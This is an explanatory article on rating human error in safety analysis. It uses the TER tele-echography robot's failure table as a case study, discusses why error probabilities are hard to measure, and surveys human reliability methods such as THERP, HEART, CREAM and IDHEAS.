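# Likelihood and severity scales for human error in safety analysis

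## Human error in a risk analysis: the basic terms and one example

Likelihood and severity scales are short, ordered lists of words that safety analysts use to rate how often something may go wrong and how much harm would follow. A likelihood scale might run from "frequent" to "impossible", and a severity scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Analysts apply them to machine parts and software as well as to people. They commonly use them for human error because they often lack reliable figures on how frequently someone will make a given mistake.

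Human error is an action or omission that departs from what a task requires. In texts on medical devices, an error in using a device is called a "use error." Analysts would like to know the human error probability, which is the chance that a person errs on one opportunity to do a given task under given conditions. If nurses on a ward enter a wrong dose 3 times in 1,000 entries, the estimate for that task on that ward is 0.003. An analyst can then treat a person's step in a procedure much like a valve or a switch, by assigning it a probability of failure. When no such estimate is available, the analyst usually describes the likelihood in words.

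### Hazard, harm and risk

In *Safety Analysis of a Medical Robot for Tele-echography* (2002), Guiochet and Vilchis define the basic terms of risk for a robot they were helping to develop. They draw on two international standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51 (1999) for safety in general and ISO 14971 (2000) for medical devices. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A sharp edge is a hazard even if it never hurts anyone, and a hazardous situation arises when people, property or the environment are exposed to it. Severity is how bad a harm is. Risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable.

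Their definition of human error is narrower than the one above. They count a failure to do a specified action as an error only if it leads to an undesirable outcome, so they would not count a wrong setting that the operator notices and corrects in time. Anyone who compares error rates needs to know which definition each rate is based on.

The work proceeds in a fixed order:

1. Define the system, its boundaries and its intended use. For the human side, analysts decide which tasks fall to people and which to the machine, then describe each human task in detail.
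2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate the risk of each hazard.
4. Evaluate the risk, that is, decide whether it is tolerable.
5. Control the risk by choosing protective measures and putting them in place.

Steps 1 to 3 make up risk analysis, and the whole sequence is risk management. The analyst uses the scales at step 3, which requires a probability and a severity for each entry. A probability is a number between 0 and 1. A likelihood level, such as "rare", is one of several ordered words or letters that indicate how often an event is expected. A list of such levels is an ordinal scale, which means the levels have an order but no defined distances between them. On a severity scale, for example, "major" is worse than "minor", but even if the levels are numbered, the scale doesn't define how much worse, or whether the step from "minor" to "major" is as large as the step from "major" to "severe".

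### A robot that holds the ultrasound probe

The robot is TER, which a French consortium of universities, hospitals and companies built for tele-echography, or ultrasound examination at a distance. Ultrasound pictures are easy to send to a distant specialist, but Banihachemi, Boidard and colleagues (2008) explain in *TER* that the way a clinician moves the probe is part of the expertise and helps the clinician understand the pictures. TER therefore lets the specialist move the probe remotely. The specialist holds a virtual probe, a mock-up mounted on a device that tracks its position and pushes back against the hand. At the patient's site, a robot resting on the patient's body repeats the movements with a real probe and returns the images and the measured force. An assistant there, typically a nurse, positions the patient, sets up the robot and can interrupt the procedure.

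In the first version, artificial muscles driven by air pressure pulled the cables that moved the probe. The designers chose them because they yield when pushed, which suits a machine in constant contact with a body whose shape is hard to model. The muscles were inaccurate and hard to control, so the team replaced them with electric motors in the second version. The human error analysis concerns the first version, while the clinical results come from the second.

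*Robot-based tele-echography* (Martinelli, Bosson and colleagues, 2007) reports on 58 patients whom doctors in Brest and Grenoble, some 1,000 km apart, examined both at the bedside and through the robot. They completed 54 of the remote examinations, and both methods detected all eight aneurysms (dangerous widenings of the aorta). The other four examinations failed for technical reasons: two faults in the specialist's hand device, one lost connection and one computer crash. The doctors recorded diagnoses, measurements, durations and satisfaction scores, but the protocol did not call for a count of the assistant's or the specialist's slips, so the lack of reported staff errors does not mean there were none.

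### A person's action as a message

To identify possible errors, the safety analysts started from a drawing in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a graphical notation that software engineers use to describe systems. In one kind of UML drawing, the sequence diagram, each participant has a vertical line, and each action is an arrow, called a message, from one line to another. Time runs down the page. When a person presses a button or enters a value, the diagram shows a message from the person to the machine, drawn the same way as a message between two pieces of software.

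In Guiochet and Vilchis's diagram of the installation of TER, the operator first connects to the specialist's site, since the connection can take a while and a patient may find it distressing to wait with a robot on the abdomen. Calibration follows, first for the patient's build and then for the robot's settings, which depend on that build. The message "set air pressure in artificial muscles" comes after all the installation and calibration steps. This order is a safety measure, because a robot without air in its muscles cannot press on anyone while the operator works around it.

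Guiochet and Vilchis used the written sequence of correct steps to identify possible errors. The operator may forget to connect to the specialist's site, place the patient in the wrong position, set the air pressure before positioning the patient, or do the calibrations in the wrong order. They also listed an act outside the planned sequence, in which the patient tries to catch the robot.

A related paper, *Generic error model of human-robot interaction*, which also uses the tele-echography robot as its example, ties error models to the message itself, so that analysts can deduce the errors automatically from the drawing. In 2004 TER's safety analysts used eleven such error types, among them omission, wrong order and wrong value. A message has a sender, a receiver, a place in the sequence, a time and often content, and any of these can be wrong. If the message about air pressure is deleted,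 the error is an omission; if it is moved up the page, the operator has acted in the wrong order; and if its content is changed, the pressure is too high or too low.

A drawing of the task is useful for a new machine because it can help analysts find errors that nobody has made yet. For an established device, analysts can search incident reports for mistakes that people have made. Guiochet and Vilchis looked for such material on medical robots, found none and had to write their own accident scenarios.

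In a later version of the approach, Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, combined the drawings with HAZOP, a technique from the process industries in which analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part of a system. The table for messages pairs guide words with features of a message in 29 ways, covering deviations such as a message that goes to the wrong receiver or is sent too often. For MIRAS, a robotic walking aid that helps patients to stand up, walk and sit down, 52 messages yielded 676 deviations to consider. The analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 163 of them, which, together with the rest of the drawings, pointed to 16 hazards. Measuring a probability for every meaningful deviation would have required well over a hundred separate figures, some for people and some for the machine.

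### How the failure table works

The TER analysts rated the errors using FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis), a table that lists each way a part or step can fail, its effects and its rated risk. FMECA grew out of FMEA, a simpler technique without the criticality rating. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, traces FMEA to a 1949 military manual. NASA had adopted FMEA by the time of the Apollo programme, Ford brought it to the car industry amid controversy over the safety of its Pinto, and hospitals later adapted it.

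An analyst fills in each row of the table, starting with a component or task and one failure mode, the way it goes wrong. The analyst then records the cause, the local effect and the effect on the whole system. Next, they rate how often the failure occurs and how severe its effect is, and combine the two ratings into a risk entry. Finally, they write down how someone would detect the failure and what should then happen.

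Guiochet and Vilchis published several completed rows in 2002. They rated occurrence on five levels, from I (improbable) to F (frequent), and severity from 1 (death or serious harm) to 3 (no harm).

| What fails | Failure mode | Effect on the system | Occurrence | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial muscle | Pierced | Muscle lengthens, pressure on the patient falls | F | 3 | F3 |
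| Artificial muscle | Breaks | A moving part strikes the patient | I | 1 | I1 |
| Control processor | Random output | Uncontrolled motion | R | 1 | R1 |
| Operator | Handles the position sensor badly during calibration | Too much pressure on the patient | F | 2 | F2 |

The operator's row has the same form as the hardware rows around it. The analysts used their drawings to trace the chain of events behind it. During calibration, the operator moves a sensor over the patient's body, and the computer builds a model of the body from a limited number of points. If the operator handles the sensor badly, the model is wrong, the controller uses it to position the robot, and the probe presses too hard. The analysts used the same drawings to find a remedy. The screen shows the operator a picture of the finished model, and the operator either accepts it or calibrates again.

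The ratings have less support than the chain of effects. Guiochet and Vilchis based the letters for the muscles on expected frequencies, which were more than once a year for a pierced muscle and never for a broken one. They give no such figure for the operator, so the F in that row is a judgement that bad handling would be common. The risk entry in the table is the two ratings side by side. Guiochet and Vilchis describe it as their product, but a letter and a numeral cannot be multiplied. The analysts then looked at each pair of ratings and decided whether the risk was acceptable.

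The 2004 analysis extended the table to the message about air pressure, with rows for three errors: the operator omits the step, does it in the wrong order, or sets the pressure too high. The robot's mechanics indicate the effect of each error. When the muscles lose air, they lengthen and the pressure on the patient drops to zero, so omitting the step leaves the robot limp. The examination cannot start, and the delay would matter most in an emergency, one of the uses the designers had in mind. Setting the pressure too early activates the robot while someone is still fitting it to the patient. Setting it too high shortens the muscles too far, and the robot may press harder than it should.

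The severity of that last error depends on how much pressure the equipment can deliver. The analysts found that they did not know the maximum pressure of the converters that supply the muscles. This finding is useful whatever the error's likelihood rating, because a designer who learns the maximum, or caps it, reduces the risk.

The analysts adopted new five-level scales for severity and likelihood. The severity levels were negligible (5), minor (4), major (3), severe (2) and catastrophic (1), and the likelihood levels were frequent, probable, occasional, rare and impossible. The lowest likelihood level had changed from "improbable" to "impossible", a stronger claim because it means that people will never make the error. The analysts rated the likelihood of the failure mode, here the error, because they found it easier to estimate than the likelihood of the harm that might follow. The definition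 of risk, however, uses the probability of the harm.

The 2004 analysts rated likelihood in words because they considered a quantitative evaluation of the probability of human error "impossible to perform". They did not argue for this premise. Two years earlier, Guiochet and Vilchis had written that nobody could evaluate a failure rate for software and, more generally, that the probability of a failure or an event is difficult to quantify. Guiochet still held a similar view in 2016. His method that year kept a column for severity but made the full risk rating optional, on the ground that the information is usually too complex or impossible to obtain. The 2004 analysts wrote that their likelihood scale needed development and that they still had to connect its levels to their eleven types of error. Those types describe how an interaction can go wrong but not why a person would err, so they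 do not help an analyst choose between "occasional" and "rare" for a forgotten step.

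## Why error rates are hard to measure

To estimate a human error probability (HEP) directly, someone watches people do a task many times, counts the errors and divides by the number of attempts. Kishani and Asadi (2018), in *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss*, give the formula:

HEP = errors observed / opportunities for error

Kishani and Asadi study data centres, where a technician replacing a failed disk may pull out a working one by mistake and make a whole group of disks unavailable. Using values from NASA, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and the US nuclear regulator, they conclude that human error probabilities usually lie between 0.001 and 0.1. That is a hundredfold range, so it gives an analyst little help with any particular task. A better figure requires a count of errors and a count of opportunities for error, and both are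 hard to measure accurately.

### Counting errors and opportunities

An observer has to decide what counts as an error. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, call errors "socially defined events" because an action that seems reasonable to one person may look like a failure to another. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The error must not be caused solely by a device failure, and it must have caused harm or been capable of causing it.

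Some cases are still doubtful. The guidance describes people testing a blood glucose meter who have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but never use the disinfectant wipe before they prick a finger. The FDA calls this a use error, although these people did what they intended and it is not obvious that any result surprised them.

The choice of what to count as an error can change the rate considerably. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) describes an experiment on a digital control room in which participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks, a rate of 4.25%. Four of the 22 were cases of hesitation or abandonment, and four more fell into a leftover group that includes timestamp problems and invalid data. Excluding those eight would lower the rate to 2.7%.

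People also correct many errors before anyone records them. *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014) reviews attempts to collect error data from nuclear control room crews. On small tasks, colleagues corrected most errors, or operators corrected their own when they had time. The FDA uses the term "close call" for a difficulty or error that could have led to harm if the user had not recovered, and it asks test staff to record each one. In everyday use there are no test staff, and people do not always notice their own mistakes.

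On the first version of TER, the operator checks the air pressure on a gauge. If the operator sets it too high, sees the needle and turns it back, the error does not appear in accident records. Those records reflect the rate of initial errors multiplied by the share of those errors that nobody catches in time. An analyst who has only the accident count cannot separate the two, so cannot tell whether better training or a better gauge would help more.

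The opportunities for error can be harder to count than the errors. British railways count signals passed at danger (SPADs), in which a train passes a red signal without permission. RSSB's *2025*, an article from the rail industry's safety body, gives an annual total of 294. To turn that into an error probability, an analyst must know how often drivers approached a red signal, and for a long time the industry had only surveys of drivers to estimate this. According to *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data*, those surveys were few and covered a small area for a short time. The 294 SPADs would represent about 1 in 17,000 approaches if drivers met five million red signals in the year, but about 1 in 68,000 if they met twenty million.

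Some errors have no countable opportunities. For example, a TER patient might try to catch the robot at any moment of an examination. The patient isn't performing a task, so an analyst can't divide the number of errors by the number of attempts, but could give a rate per hour or per examination.

### What a run without errors shows

Suppose that an analyst has solved the counting problems and then sees no errors. The formula gives a probability of zero, which nobody should believe after a short trial. The analyst can still work out how high the true probability could plausibly be. If every attempt has the same error probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

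p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a task is attempted n times without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error probability is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. If the true probability were higher than this limit, a run without errors would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Attempts without an error | 95% upper bound | Where a sample of this size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | Minimum user group in an FDA validation test |
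| 54 | 5.4% | Completed remote examinations in the TER trial |
| 300 | 1% | |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | Nuclear simulator studies of the late 1980s |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

To show with 95% confidence that an error happens less than once in 1,000 attempts, an analyst needs about 3,000 attempts without an error. If 15 users each try a task once and none makes an error, the upper bound on the error rate is still 18%, and one error raises it to about 28%. The attempts must also be independent. 300 attempts by 15 people provide less evidence than 300 attempts by 300 people, because someone who misreads a dial once may misread it every time.

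The 1,600 attempts in the table come from simulator studies that Massaiu cites, in which crews made no significant deviations. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, describes the same difficulty with 14 licensed crews at the Halden research simulator in Norway. When all 14 completed an action, the researchers could not tell whether crews would fail at it once in 100 times or once in 100,000. Fourteen successes are 87% likely at a failure rate of 1 in 100 and almost certain at 1 in 100,000, so the result does little to distinguish the two rates. Failures are far more informative. If seven crews out of seven fail, the same arithmetic puts the failure probability above 65%.

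The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users for validation testing, the final test of a device's design. With 15 participants, an error that one user in 100 would make has an 86% chance of not appearing. The test is meant to show which part of the device led to an error, and why, so that the manufacturer can change it. The agency states that the purpose is not to measure how frequent any error is. In one of the guidance's invented examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient, and two others say that the same screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen without needing to know the error rate, and in a new test nobody makes the error.

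The minimum of 15 rests partly on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried out a piece of software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of its known problems on average, and every sample found at least 90%. Zampa, in *Making Way for Probability in Human Factors (Part I)*, objects that this result depends on how common the problems were. If all the problems are equally common, each must affect about 21% of users for 15 people to find 97% of them. A test with 15 people will miss most errors that affect one user in 200, and Zampa suspects that the most serious errors are often rare. In its own appendix, the FDA concedes that the usual sample-size calculations assume a fixed and equal chance of encountering each problem, and that this assumption does not hold in the real world.

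The FDA revised its human factors guidance for medical devices in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision introduces new definitions, shortens the section on documentation and removes an appendix on report structure. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports no fundamental change to what the agency expects of validation tests.

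### Why a rate does not carry over

Engineers can often measure a component's failure rate because they have thousands of near-identical copies. Kishani and Asadi took some of their data from a university data centre with room for more than 27,000 disk drives. If that many drives ran for a month without a failure, the monthly failure probability would have an upper bound of about 1 in 9,000. Failure rates vary with a drive's age and model, but engineers have enough drives to measure how the rate changes, and Kishani and Asadi could use failure curves fitted to field data. For the technicians' error probability, they had to rely on the published range of 0.001 to 0.1. The uncertainty matters because, at a probability of 0.1, human error could increase data loss tenfold.

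Human performance varies with circumstances much more than equipment performance does. Early simulator researchers hoped to find a basic error rate for each action that didn't depend on the plant or situation, as engineers do for a valve. They then had to decide whether the same action in two different emergencies was the same task. Massaiu quotes the psychologist Neville Moray as saying "No such thing exists" about a single number that holds in every context.

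Context can have a large effect, as the Halden crews showed. They had to identify and isolate a ruptured steam generator, once in a textbook version of the accident and once in a version where a broken steam line and failed sensors hid the usual radiation signals. The harder version gave them considerable trouble. The written procedure did not lead them to the right place, so most of the crews that succeeded did so by interpreting a rising water level. Bye also found it difficult to attribute a failure to one cause. A poor procedure might contribute, but a crew with better training could often work around it.

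Error rates also fall as people get used to a machine, so a rate from the first months may be too high for later use. In the TER trial, all four failed examinations came near the start, though Martinelli and colleagues attributed them mainly to technical faults in an immature prototype. The person at the patient's side also varied from day to day between a nurse, a resident and a physician, so an error rate for the whole trial would have averaged over all three.

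The trial also shows how little history a new device has. The first version of TER had been used to examine only anatomical phantoms (artificial bodies) and one healthy volunteer, with one radiologist and two gynaecologists taking part, before its designers replaced the air muscles. The second version had no air pressure to set, so the error rate for that step became irrelevant. Massaiu describes the same problem at nuclear plants, where a count of departures from a procedure step may be useless once someone rewrites the step.

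A test can create opportunities for error that do not arise in ordinary use, but it may also change behaviour. The FDA rules out asking participants in a validation test to think aloud, because people do not do so when they actually use a device. It also wants a gap between training and testing, an hour in some cases and days in others, because people forget what they have learned. When interviews show that an unrealistic condition caused an error, the manufacturer may classify the error as a "test artifact". This is sensible, but it gives the manufacturer another decision about what to count. Tests can distort an error rate in either direction, since participants may take more care because someone is watching or less because no patient can be harmed.

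Analysts cannot assign a rate to an error they have not thought of. The FDA notes that many use errors are discovered only when people try a device. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of nuclear operators' errors, compares a list of possible failures that experts drew up with a list from recorded performance. The experts concentrated on actions that change the state of the plant and tended to overlook simple actions that people performed inconsistently.

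### Rates from recorded actions

Analysts can sometimes calculate an error rate when a system records what people do. A recent example is the control room experiment with 22 errors in 518 tasks, a rate of 4.25%. If the tasks were independent, the 95% range is roughly 3% to 6%, which is narrow enough to be useful. The result also agrees with the 4% to 6% that the researchers expected from past events. Individual participants' rates ranged from 2.33% to 6.98%, though with so few errors, some of that spread may be chance. The figure applies to people who use that interface for tasks of that type. *InSight-R* also warns that its experimental data may include errors that are less likely to occur in a working plant.

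The railways now have a better count of opportunities for error. Researchers at the University of Huddersfield combined public data on train positions and signal states to work out when a train approached a red signal. Their first study, *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data*, covered 94 million train approaches. Analysts can use the data to compare individual signals, which matters because the chance of meeting a red differs greatly between them. However, according to Rail Technical Strategy's *Data fusion tells us the number of signals approached at red*, the feeds cover only about half of train movements in Great Britain. Dividing the national total of signals passed at danger (SPADs) by the red signals approached in that half would give a rate about twice as high as it should be, so the SPADs must be counted from the same half.

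Nuclear plant crews regularly train in simulators, and these sessions provide data on errors. SACADA, a system from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, records successes and failures in the sessions, along with the mental demands of each task. An analyst studying another task can then use the failure rate of a recorded task with similar demands, on the assumption that similar demands produce similar error rates. When Massaiu wrote in 2014, no public data bank of this kind existed. Earlier American databases had closed, and plants were reluctant to share sensitive records.

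In all of these cases, people do similar tasks many times on existing equipment. A prototype that three doctors have tried has no comparable record of use.

### What "impossible to quantify" can mean

In *Toward a Human-Centered UML for Risk Analysis*, Guiochet, Motet and colleagues judged it "impossible" to determine a human error rate for TER. This could mean that no stable rate exists, that one exists but nobody has measured it, that any measurement would be too imprecise to use, or that people would trust the number too much. Each claim would need different evidence, and for TER some could be true while others are false.

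A human error probability is defined for given conditions. For trained nurses with a clearly marked gauge and no time pressure, the rate of setting the air pressure too high might be fairly steady from month to month. The claim that no stable rate exists is correct for a rate meant to hold everywhere, since nobody should expect one probability to cover both a practised nurse at a planned examination and a newcomer in an emergency.

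The claim that nobody has measured the rate fits TER best. In 2004, the project had no records for the air-pressure step and hardly any use from which to make them. But the team could have collected data without a patient or a robot by putting the valve, gauge and instructions on a bench and asking nurses to set the pressure. If 300 nurses had each set it correctly, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 1%, at least for work on a bench.

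How precise a measurement must be depends on the decision it has to support. If the assistants had set up the robot without error in all 54 completed examinations, the upper bound on the error rate would still have been 5.4%, which would give little assurance about an error that could injure a patient. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would have required about 3,000 error-free examinations, which would have taken the two hospitals more than fifty years at 58 patients a year. A small sample can be enough to show that an error is too frequent. If 5 nurses out of 15 had set the pressure too high, the 95% range would run from about 12% to 62%, and even 12% would justify a redesign.

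One worry is that readers will trust a number too much. Adhikari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in a model leads to overconfidence in the probabilities it produces, particularly when someone uses them to decide whether to license a system. Zampa borrows the phrase "worse than useless" for poor measurements that lead to poor decisions, and many medical device specialists prefer to judge use errors by severity alone. On TER, an entry of 0.001 beside "pressure too high" might have reassured the team enough that nobody asked what the maximum pressure was. This risk is a good reason to show how uncertain a figure is, but it does not make the figure impossible to obtain, and a word such as "rare" could have reassured the team just as much.

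The TER analysts were therefore right that they had no usable error rate, and any trial they could have run would have been too small to show that a dangerous error was rare. But "impossible" is too strong a word for a step that people could have practised on a bench.

### Probability as a degree of belief

So far, a probability has meant a frequency, the share of attempts on which people err in the long run. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed another reading in the 1920s and 1930s. On their subjectivist view, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes that something will happen, as revealed by the bets they are willing to make. Someone who thinks 5 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next operator sets the pressure too high has a probability of 0.05 for that error. Assigning this probability requires no trials. The person's probabilities only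 have to be consistent with one another, so that no combination of bets at those prices would guarantee them a loss.

A subjectivist would reply to Guiochet and colleagues that they already had beliefs about how likely each error was. In their failure table, they rated it "probable" that an operator would forget to set the air pressure and "occasional" that one would set it too high, so they evidently thought the omission more likely. Even without frequency data, they could have given the odds at which they would bet on each error. Those odds would have conveyed more than the two words, including how much more likely they thought the omission was.

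An estimated error rate may contain very little information about operators. Two analysts with the same drawings and no data could give 0.001 and 0.1, and each could be internally consistent. A single figure also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One analyst might get 0.05 from 3,000 recorded settings and another from a hunch, and their table entries would look identical. One further error should hardly change the estimate based on records, but it could reasonably double the one based on a hunch.

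Analysts who disagree about an error rate should move closer to agreement as they see more evidence, but small trials have little effect. If one analyst believed that crews fail at an action once in 100 attempts and another believed once in 100,000, the 14 successes at Halden would give neither much reason to change their estimate. An analyst who states a degree of belief therefore needs to state its basis too, or readers may mistake a guess for a measurement.

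## How human reliability analysis calculates an error probability

An analyst can estimate the error probability for an unmeasured task by adjusting the error rate of a similar task. The analyst then needs error rates only for general kinds of action, such as reading a dial, and rules for adjusting them to local conditions. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the family of methods for doing this. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, count about fifty of them worldwide. Many come from the nuclear industry, where a plant's risk analysis requires a probability for each important human action as well as for each pump and valve.

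### THERP: one step at a time

THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) is among the oldest and most widely used of these methods. Alan Swain developed it at Sandia National Laboratories, and in 1983 Swain and Guttmann published the full version as a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The handbook's tables list nominal values, which are error probabilities for a general kind of action under ordinary conditions.

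*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) includes a worked example in which a reactor has a small leak of cooling water. Part of the response takes place outside the control room, where an operator in protective clothing has to check valves and close off rooms on three levels of the plant.

The analyst first splits the task into steps, which involves visiting the plant, having an operator talk through the procedure, and listing the errors that could occur at each step. Bell and Swain list four errors for this part of the response, all of them omissions.

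The analyst next looks up a nominal value for each error, choosing the table entry by what the person has to do, even if the equipment is different. The operator outside the control room works from spoken instructions and has three things to remember, so the analyst uses the entry for forgetting an item from a short spoken list, which is 0.01.

The analyst then adjusts for performance shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower an error probability. For experienced staff under moderately high stress, the handbook doubles the probability for simple step-by-step actions and multiplies it by five for actions that involve monitoring or decisions. Protective clothing doubles the probability again, because people who are hot and uncomfortable hurry to finish.

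The analyst then corrects for dependence, the influence of one person or action on another. If the senior operator forgets to order the work, a colleague may remind them, and Bell and Swain estimate that this possibility halves the first probability.

| Error | Nominal value | After stress and clothing | After dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room operator forgets to order the tasks | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
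| Operator forgets to check the first valve | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Operator forgets to check or open the pump-room valves | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Operator forgets to isolate the pump rooms | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Finally, the analyst combines the figures in an event tree. Each step splits into a success branch and a failure branch, and the success branch leads to the next step. The chance of completing everything correctly is the product along the success branches:

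0.99 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.876

The chance of at least one error is therefore about 12%. The nominal values alone would have given about 4%, so the adjustments account for two-thirds of the result. Bell and Swain concede that doubling twice may be too pessimistic for some analyses.

They use the same procedure for the operators inside the control room and get a failure probability of 8.2%. Including an alarm that could alert operators to a missed step lowers it to 7.3%. They then test two design changes, replacing a chart recorder with a digital meter and making a graph easier to read, which together lower the probability to 4.2%. A comparison like this can be useful even if all the probabilities are somewhat wrong, because it shows a designer which display contributes most to the risk.

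Analysts rely on judgement at every stage. Most of the nominal values are extrapolations from tasks outside nuclear plants, and an analyst has to decide whether the table entry is close enough to the real task. Each value also has a range, which for 0.01 is usually a factor of three either way, from about 0.003 to 0.03. Bell and Swain state that these bounds rest on subjective judgement, unlike the confidence limits an analyst can calculate from a run of error-free attempts.

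### How one error affects the next

A second check reduces risk only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If two people read the same badly lit gauge, or the second trusts the first, they may well make the same mistake. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person errs given that the first has erred. In the formulas, k is the second person's basic error probability, which assumes the two are independent. The figures below use 0.01 for both people.

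| Dependence | Formula | Second check fails, given that the first failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

With independent checks, an error gets past both people once in 10,000 times. Under high dependence, it gets past both about once in 200 times, half as often as with no second check. For basic probabilities of 0.01 or less, Bell and Swain allow analysts to use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 instead of the formulas.

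The choice of level therefore matters a great deal, but Bell and Swain say there are no "cut-and-dried rules" for it. In their control room, one operator handles the panels while another is on the phone to the colleague outside. They judged that the operator on the phone would catch the other's mistakes about half the time, so they chose high dependence. The five levels form an ordinal scale, much like "frequent" to "impossible", but each of the five has a published number that another analyst can dispute or replace.

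Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the weights in THERP's dependence formulas (5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high) never had a documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have started to estimate the weights from SHEEP, a data collection that Idaho National Laboratory runs on simplified simulators. It covers 36 students and 36 professional operators. They used the students' results because the professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For each pair of actions, they calculated how often students who failed the first action also failed the second, and compared this rate with an assumed basic probability of 0.001. The eight pairs they list have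 weights from 20% to 100%, but each weight depends on only one or two students who failed both actions. In one pair, only one of 16 students failed the first action, and that student also failed the second, so the weight is 100%. The results are preliminary and far too few to replace the old weights.

### HEART: one task and its conditions

HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which J. C. Williams proposed in 1985, is quicker to use. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, describe how it works. The analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal value, and then selects from 38 "error-producing conditions", HEART's term for performance shaping factors. Each condition has a multiplier, the most by which it can raise the error probability. The analyst judges what proportion of that full effect applies,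 from 0 to 1, and calculates:

HEP = nominal value × product of [(multiplier − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]

A condition with a proportion of 0 has no effect, and one with a proportion of 1 has its full multiplier.

HEART was available when the TER team wrote that a quantitative evaluation was impossible. One of its generic types is shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. That is a fair description of setting the air pressure in the robot's muscles, and its nominal value is 0.003. Suppose that the assistant is unfamiliar with the robot and short of time. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity and 11 for time pressure. An analyst who thinks these conditions apply only slightly might choose proportions of 0.1 and 0.2:

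0.003 × 2.6 × 3.0 = 0.023

A colleague who chooses 0.3 and 0.5 gets:

0.003 × 5.8 × 6.0 = 0.10

The first analyst expects one error in about 43 settings and the second expects one in ten. They agree on the type of task, the conditions and the multipliers, and differ only in the proportions, for which neither has a measurement. Bell and Holroyd list this subjectivity among HEART's weaknesses. They also warn that an analyst may count a condition twice when the generic task description already implies it, and that HEART has no model of dependence.

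The formula can also produce impossible results. If unfamiliarity, time pressure and a third condition with a multiplier of 6 all apply in full, the product is 3.4, and the analyst has to cut it to 1. SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses, avoids this with a correction. If N is the nominal value and M is the product of the multipliers, then:

HEP = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1]

This never exceeds 1, and for the same three conditions it gives 0.77.

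Some multipliers have stronger evidence behind them than others. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, some because new studies supported them and others because nothing new contradicted them. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3, and added a new condition, distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4. The multiplier for having more people present than a task needs, now 1.2, is based on three studies, including one of learner drivers who took their test with another candidate in the car.

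Methods can also assign different factors to the same condition. For experienced staff monitoring a display under moderately high stress, THERP's factor is 5. In HEART, the maximum factor for high emotional stress was 1.3 until Bell and Williams raised it to 2. The two methods define stress differently, and a HEART analyst might also apply a factor for time pressure, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on the choice of method.

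### CREAM and IDHEAS

Later methods give more weight to the situation and to a person's thinking. CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, starts from the working conditions. In the basic version, the analyst rates nine of them, including available time, training and the quality of procedures, and counts how many improve or worsen performance. The counts determine which of four levels of control over the situation applies, from "strategic" down to "scrambled", and each level has a range of probabilities. The range for "tactical" control, the second best, is 0.001 to 0.1, which is at least as wide as the range Kishani and Asadi found for human error in general. A more detailed version of CREAM gives single values. Bell and Holroyd judged in 2009 that the method needed further development.

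The NRC's own recent method is IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System). As Xing and Chang explain, it separates the chance that people run out of time from the chance that they fail despite having enough. To estimate the second, the analyst considers five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. Each has a list of ways to fail, such as looking at the wrong source of information. The simplest formula for the probability of one such failure is:

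P = P₀ × (w₁ + w₂ + …) × R

P₀ is the error probability under good conditions, each w is the weight of one poor condition, and R accounts for interactions between conditions. Analysts can set R to 1 if they assume the conditions don't interact.

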